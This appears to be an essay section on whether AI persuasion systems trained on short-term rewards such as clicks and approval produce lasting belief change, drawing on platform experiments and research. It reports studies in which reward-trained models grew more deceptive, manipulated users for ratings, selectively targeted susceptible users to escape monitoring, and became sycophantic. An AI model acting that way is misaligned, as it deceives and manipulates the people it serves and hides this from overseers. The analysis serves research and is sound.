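If the same share of every message's effect lasts, the message with the largest immediate effect also has the largest lasting effect. If the share varies, that may not be true. Suppose an emotional appeal moves people by 10 points but only 10% of that effect lasts, which leaves 1 point. An explanation moves them by 8 points and 40% of that effect lasts, which leaves 3.2 points. A system rewarded for the immediate effect would choose the emotional appeal.

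### How often short tests mislead platforms

Platforms face a version of this problem in their own business, because they care about revenue and users over a quarter or a year, but most of their experiments last two weeks or less. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises what 26 experts, mostly from the platforms, know about predicting long-run results from short tests.

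The experts considered that effects rarely reversed direction. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. This is fairly good news for anyone who trains on short-run outcomes, but two months is not very long, and Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies also tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, so the long tests are not a representative sample.

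The known exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook gave a random group of users a version of its feed with fewer penalties for low-quality posts, including clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. People watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, users at first searched more to complete the same task, then gradually came back less often.

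These exceptions matter more for persuasion than their rarity suggests. Many product tests change a layout or a notification, whereas a model that writes ads changes the content itself. If training on clicks pushes that content towards clickbait, it becomes the kind of content for which short tests are most likely to show an effect in the wrong direction.

### Predicting the long run from early outcomes

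A platform could try to base its reward on a prediction of the long-run result instead of waiting for that result. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) describe how to combine several early outcomes, called surrogates, into such a prediction.

1. In past records that contain both early and long-run outcomes, fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from the early ones and from people's background characteristics.
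2. In a new experiment, use that model to calculate a predicted long-run outcome for each participant. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index in the control group from the average index in the treated group.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job training programme with nine years of employment records. An index built from the first six quarters gave an estimate close to the effect observed over the full nine years, with a 35% smaller standard error. The index can give a more precise estimate than the full records because it leaves out later ups and downs in employment that have nothing to do with the programme.

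The method depends on surrogacy, which requires that people with the same early outcomes and background have the same long-run prospects whether or not they received the treatment. For an ad, the message must affect the long run only through the early outcomes in the index. The method also depends on comparability, which requires early outcomes to predict the long run equally well in the old records and in the new experiment.

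A misleading headline breaks these conditions. Suppose the shoe shop wants regular customers and has a year of records from honest ads. In those records, 10% of the people who clicked became regulars, compared with 1% of those who did not. Among those who clicked, the rate was 18% for the half who stayed to look around the site and 2% for the half who left at once. The shop now tries a headline that raises the click rate from 3% to 6% by promising something the page does not contain. All the extra visitors leave at once, and they are no more likely to become regulars than if they had never clicked.

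| | Honest headline | Misleading headline |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked and stayed | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Clicked and left at once | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Did not click | 97% | 94% |
| Regular customers predicted from clicks alone | 1.27% | 1.54% |
| Regular customers predicted from clicks and staying | 1.27% | 1.30% |
| Actual regular customers | 1.27% | 1.27% |

An index based on clicks alone predicts a 21% increase in regular customers, although the headline has produced no increase. Adding a second early outcome removes most of the error. Athey and colleagues use almost the same example, a clickbait ad judged by clicks, and recommend adding time spent on the website. They compare the danger to "teaching to the test", where a school raises scores without improving what pupils learn.

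Training a model on the index would bring some of the error back, because the model would learn to raise whatever the index contains. It might learn to keep visitors on the site by making the price hard to find. One of the platform experts gave a similar example. If people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a company can raise day 7 activity by sending everybody a notification every seven days, but that activity will no longer predict who stays.

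Even without such gaming, the index can overestimate long-run effects. People with a lot of free time click more this week and also return more next year, so clicking looks more valuable in the records than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains this bias and notes that a change may even raise engagement while lowering retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The data used to build the index cannot reveal such errors, so finding them requires waiting for the long-run outcome in at least a few experiments.

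For beliefs, a more basic obstacle is that the first step requires past records of the long-run outcome. Platforms have years of purchase records, but their ordinary records don't show what people believe. To build an index of lasting belief, a platform would have to ask people what they think months after they saw an ad. It could pay for such surveys, but it would be relying on the kind of evidence that its own records were supposed to improve on.

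### What people learn from seeing ads

Ads can have lasting effects that an advertiser does not want. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured whether people learn to ignore the ads beside its search results.

Google showed two groups different ads for about three months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from the groups' earlier experience. Comparing clicks during the three months would not have isolated this effect, because a group that sees more ads will click more on them regardless of what it has learned. To follow the change as it happened, Google also drew a fresh group each day from people who normally saw ordinary ads and showed them the experimental ads for that day only. They saw the same ads as the long-term group but lacked its months of experience.

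*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people became less willing to click on search ads after a run of poor ones and more willing after good ones. An ad's quality meant its relevance to the search and the quality of the page it led to. People's willingness to click changed quickly at first, then more slowly as it approached a new level.

This learning can reverse the result of a short test. Suppose extra ads raise total clicks by 10% at first, but users then become 12% less likely to click on any ad. The long-run total is 1.10 × 0.88, or about 97% of the original number of clicks. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reported that this was good for users and for business.

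A misleading ad gets a click today and makes the reader a little less likely to click on other companies' ads next month. The reward includes the click but none of the later losses. A platform has a reason to care about those losses even if the advertiser doesn't. In 2011, Google changed its auction to put more weight on how satisfied people were after clicking.

A platform also loses most of its advantage in data volume when it measures long-run outcomes. Each of Google's studies lasted about three months and supplied a single data point for the model that predicts long-run effects. Hohnhold and colleagues found it odd to have "extremely small data at Google".

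Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran a longer test from June 2014 to April 2016. It randomly assigned listeners to hear different numbers of audio ads and kept them in the same group throughout. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for almost 35 million people. The group assigned the fewest ads got an average of 2.7 per hour, and the group assigned the most got 5.0.

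By the last month of the experiment, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening by 2.1%. The estimated effect was only about a third as large after one month, and it kept growing for more than a year. About 82% of the loss came from people listening on fewer days or stopping altogether, rather than listening less on the days they used Pandora. Records of individual sessions would not show this. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users, in which listening again took over a year to settle, while decisions to subscribe settled in less than six months.

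The short-term and long-term results at Pandora at least pointed in the same direction. A platform that knew the usual ratio between them could multiply a one-month result by three and choose correctly. But it could not rely on ordinary records. When Goli and colleagues estimated the same effects without using the random assignment, several standard methods gave biased answers, and some got the direction wrong.

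Both companies varied the number or overall quality of the ads people saw, and measured habits such as clicking and listening. Neither measured whether the ads changed what people believed about the products.

### Removing political ads before an election

The best test of beliefs on a platform comes from the 2020 American presidential election. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of a random subset of these users for the last six weeks of the campaign and showed them other ads instead. The academic researchers collaborated with Meta but controlled the analysis and the text.

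Facebook users who kept their political ads saw 23 a week on average, and the most exposed 1% saw at least 175. After the election, the researchers compared people who had seen the ads with people who had not, and detected no difference in political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, turnout, donations or opinions of Donald Trump.

The estimates were precise enough to rule out large changes in belief. The effect on opinions of Trump was at most 0.024 standard deviations, or 0.6 points on a 100-point scale with the standard deviation of 25 used earlier. The effects on knowledge, polarisation and trust in the election were at most 0.043 standard deviations, or about one point. By comparison, a single conversation with a leading AI model moved attitudes by about 10 points in the levers study.

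That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the conversations, because opinions of Trump were unusually settled by October 2020, and most participants in the levers study had probably thought much less about their assigned topic. Also, only 26% of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw were meant to persuade, while 46% were meant to raise donations and 17% to collect information about the user. Campaigns showed the ads mainly to their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. A campaign paying for immediate action might behave this way, and the ads left most people's beliefs unchanged.

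The ads may still have been worth the money. By the broader of two definitions, the presidential campaigns spent only $1.39 per Facebook user on ads for the user's own party, after subtracting ads for the other side. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that television ads gain about six votes per $1,000. At that rate, $1.39 would gain 0.008 votes per person, well inside the experiment's 95% interval of −0.002 to 0.042. The researchers would have needed about 14 times as many participants to detect an effect that small reliably.

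The same is true of donations. The interval allows for up to $2,208 in extra contributions per $1,000 spent, so fundraising ads alone might have paid for themselves. Ads can be worth buying at Facebook's prices even when their effect on voters' beliefs is too small to matter.

The 2020 results show that well-funded campaigns, using a platform with an excellent system for delivering ads, can fill people's feeds for six weeks without changing their opinions much. The final survey took place within two weeks of the election, early enough to detect effects that would have faded by Christmas, and it found none. But the people who wrote these ads did not have a language model trained on millions of outcomes, so the results do not set a limit on what such a model could do.

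### Beliefs one and two months after talking to an AI

Laboratory studies have found lasting changes of belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI model that answered with evidence tailored to them. They report that belief in the theory fell by about 20%, so someone who began 80% confident would typically end at 64%. The effect remained two months later. It appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell.

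The levers study found less durable effects. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants a month after they had talked with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in their political attitudes remained. At that rate, a shift of 10 points would shrink to about 4.

A single follow-up cannot show how much of the effect will last. If 60% of the remaining change disappeared every month, only about 6% of the original change would be left after three months, but if most of the loss came in the first few days, much of the 4 points could last for years. The conspiracy study may have found more lasting effects because it addressed factual claims that specific evidence can refute, while the levers study covered policies on which people have competing values and will hear other arguments.

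These results are the best evidence that AI can produce durable belief change, but they did not come from models that learned from clicks or purchases. In both studies, the researchers told the model to persuade and had it talk with each person for several minutes. The models relied heavily on facts and evidence, which was the weakest strategy for getting signatures in the second petition experiment. A model rewarded for signatures might therefore use facts and evidence less, even though that approach has the best record of changing beliefs for months. That is a guess, because the follow-up figures cover whole conversations and do not show which tactics produced the lasting changes.

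Laboratory training has also focused on short-term effects. The levers study trained its reward model on immediate answers, and its one-month follow-up was part of an earlier experiment that didn't use that model. These results therefore don't show whether the extra persuasiveness from the reward model would have lasted.

A laboratory could instead train on answers collected after one month. If 40% of the effect remains, the difference between two persuaders is also about 40% as large, so by the sample-size rule the laboratory needs 1/0.4², or about six, times as many people. The 3,400 people per persuader calculated earlier would become about 21,000, before allowing for participants who never come back. This is expensive but possible, because the laboratory can contact the same people again.

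### Tactics that win quick approval

If the reward is decided before the listener can discover a mistake, training does not penalize false claims that help to win it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what models learn from such a reward, using simulated audiences. Two small models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from the Llama family, wrote sales pitches for electronic products based on their Amazon descriptions. Another language model played 20 customers with different personalities, who compared two pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

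According to the study's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The trained Llama model won about 56.3% of contests against the untrained version, 6.3 points above the 50% expected from equal pitches, so the 6.3% is not a rise in sales volume. The two figures also come from different versions of the training.

| Training of the Llama model | Share of contests won | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
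|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.28% |
| Imitating winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% (up 5.7%) |
| The same, plus predicting comments | 55.9% | 2.60% (up 14.0%) |

The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand, a difference that chance could easily produce in a test of 1,024 products. For election campaigns, the summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes from Llama with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from a different model, Qwen.

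The evidence is stronger for social media posts. When the Qwen model learned from simulated readers, the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, much more than chance would explain. But disinformation in the Llama model's posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training. Across the two models and five kinds of harmful content, El and Zou found an increase in nine cases out of ten. So rewarding quick approval usually made the models' posts somewhat less honest, though the size of the effect varied widely.

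In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After training, the model described the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone. The detail appealed to the simulated customers, who could not complain about it because they never received the case. Real customers would return some of the cases, and a reward based on purchases minus refunds would penalize the claim.

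Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches. El and Zou showed participants pairs of texts and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama model's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This suggests that simulated customers can substitute for real ones in learning what appeals to people at first sight. However, El and Zou only asked a survey question and did not measure purchases or follow up with participants.

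Other evidence suggests that rewarding approval can lead to flattery and selective manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. When only 2% of users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everybody else. A platform that checked average conversations for manipulation could easily miss this.

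OpenAI had a similar experience with real users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and it began to withdraw the update within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, combined with other changes, had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Before the release, the new version had seemed slightly off to some of OpenAI's expert testers, but the company went ahead because small A/B tests suggested that users liked it.

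The tactics in these studies mostly win approval by telling people what they want to hear or by inventing attractive details. An assistant that agrees with everything has little opportunity to change anyone's mind, although flattery might help it persuade people in the long run by earning their trust.

### When a belief does not have to last

Many persuaders do not need beliefs to last. A voter who changes her mind the day before an election and changes it back the day after has still cast her vote. Donors usually cannot get their money back once their enthusiasm has passed. For these goals, a reward based only on the immediate action measures what the persuader wants, so the lack of follow-up is not a weakness.

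A quick action can also start a longer relationship. People who signed the petitions also agreed to receive updates, so the campaign could contact them again. About 62% of the political ads that Facebook users saw in 2020 used targeting based on data from the advertiser, such as lists of people a campaign already knew. Repeated messages can offset the fading of each one. Suppose each message moves someone by 10 points and 40% of the accumulated change survives each month. With one message a month, the total eventually peaks at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, just after each message and falls to about 7 before the next. This assumes that the tenth message works as well as the first, which the Google and Pandora results give some reason to doubt.

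Platforms can also train on longer-term rewards, such as whether customers come back, whether they cancel subscriptions, or their lifetime value, meaning the total profit the company expects from them. The surrogate index, which uses early outcomes to estimate long-term effects, makes this more practical. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used it to estimate how an intervention would affect revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the actual 18-month revenue. But choosing customers directly by revenue over one to six months did no detectably better than the company's existing practice.

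Rewarding lifetime value would discourage the invented silicone case, because disappointed customers tend not to return, but it would not discourage false beliefs that customers never find out are false. Someone who buys a useless supplement every month for five years, convinced that it prevents colds, has a very high lifetime value. Training a model to maximise lifetime value would directly reward it for creating and maintaining that conviction, even though the platform would have no record of the belief.

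So training on behaviour could produce lasting beliefs when those beliefs keep people paying. The obstacle is again the amount of data. A platform can record a click within seconds, but it takes five years to learn whether a customer stays for five years. The platform can use a prediction of the customer's long-term value instead, but that prediction can become inaccurate as soon as a model starts writing messages unlike those in the old records. Lasting changes in political belief are even harder to produce this way. A recurring donation gives a campaign some evidence of continued support, but most people never donate, and the campaign can't tell from its records that an opponent has changed their mind unless somebody asks them.
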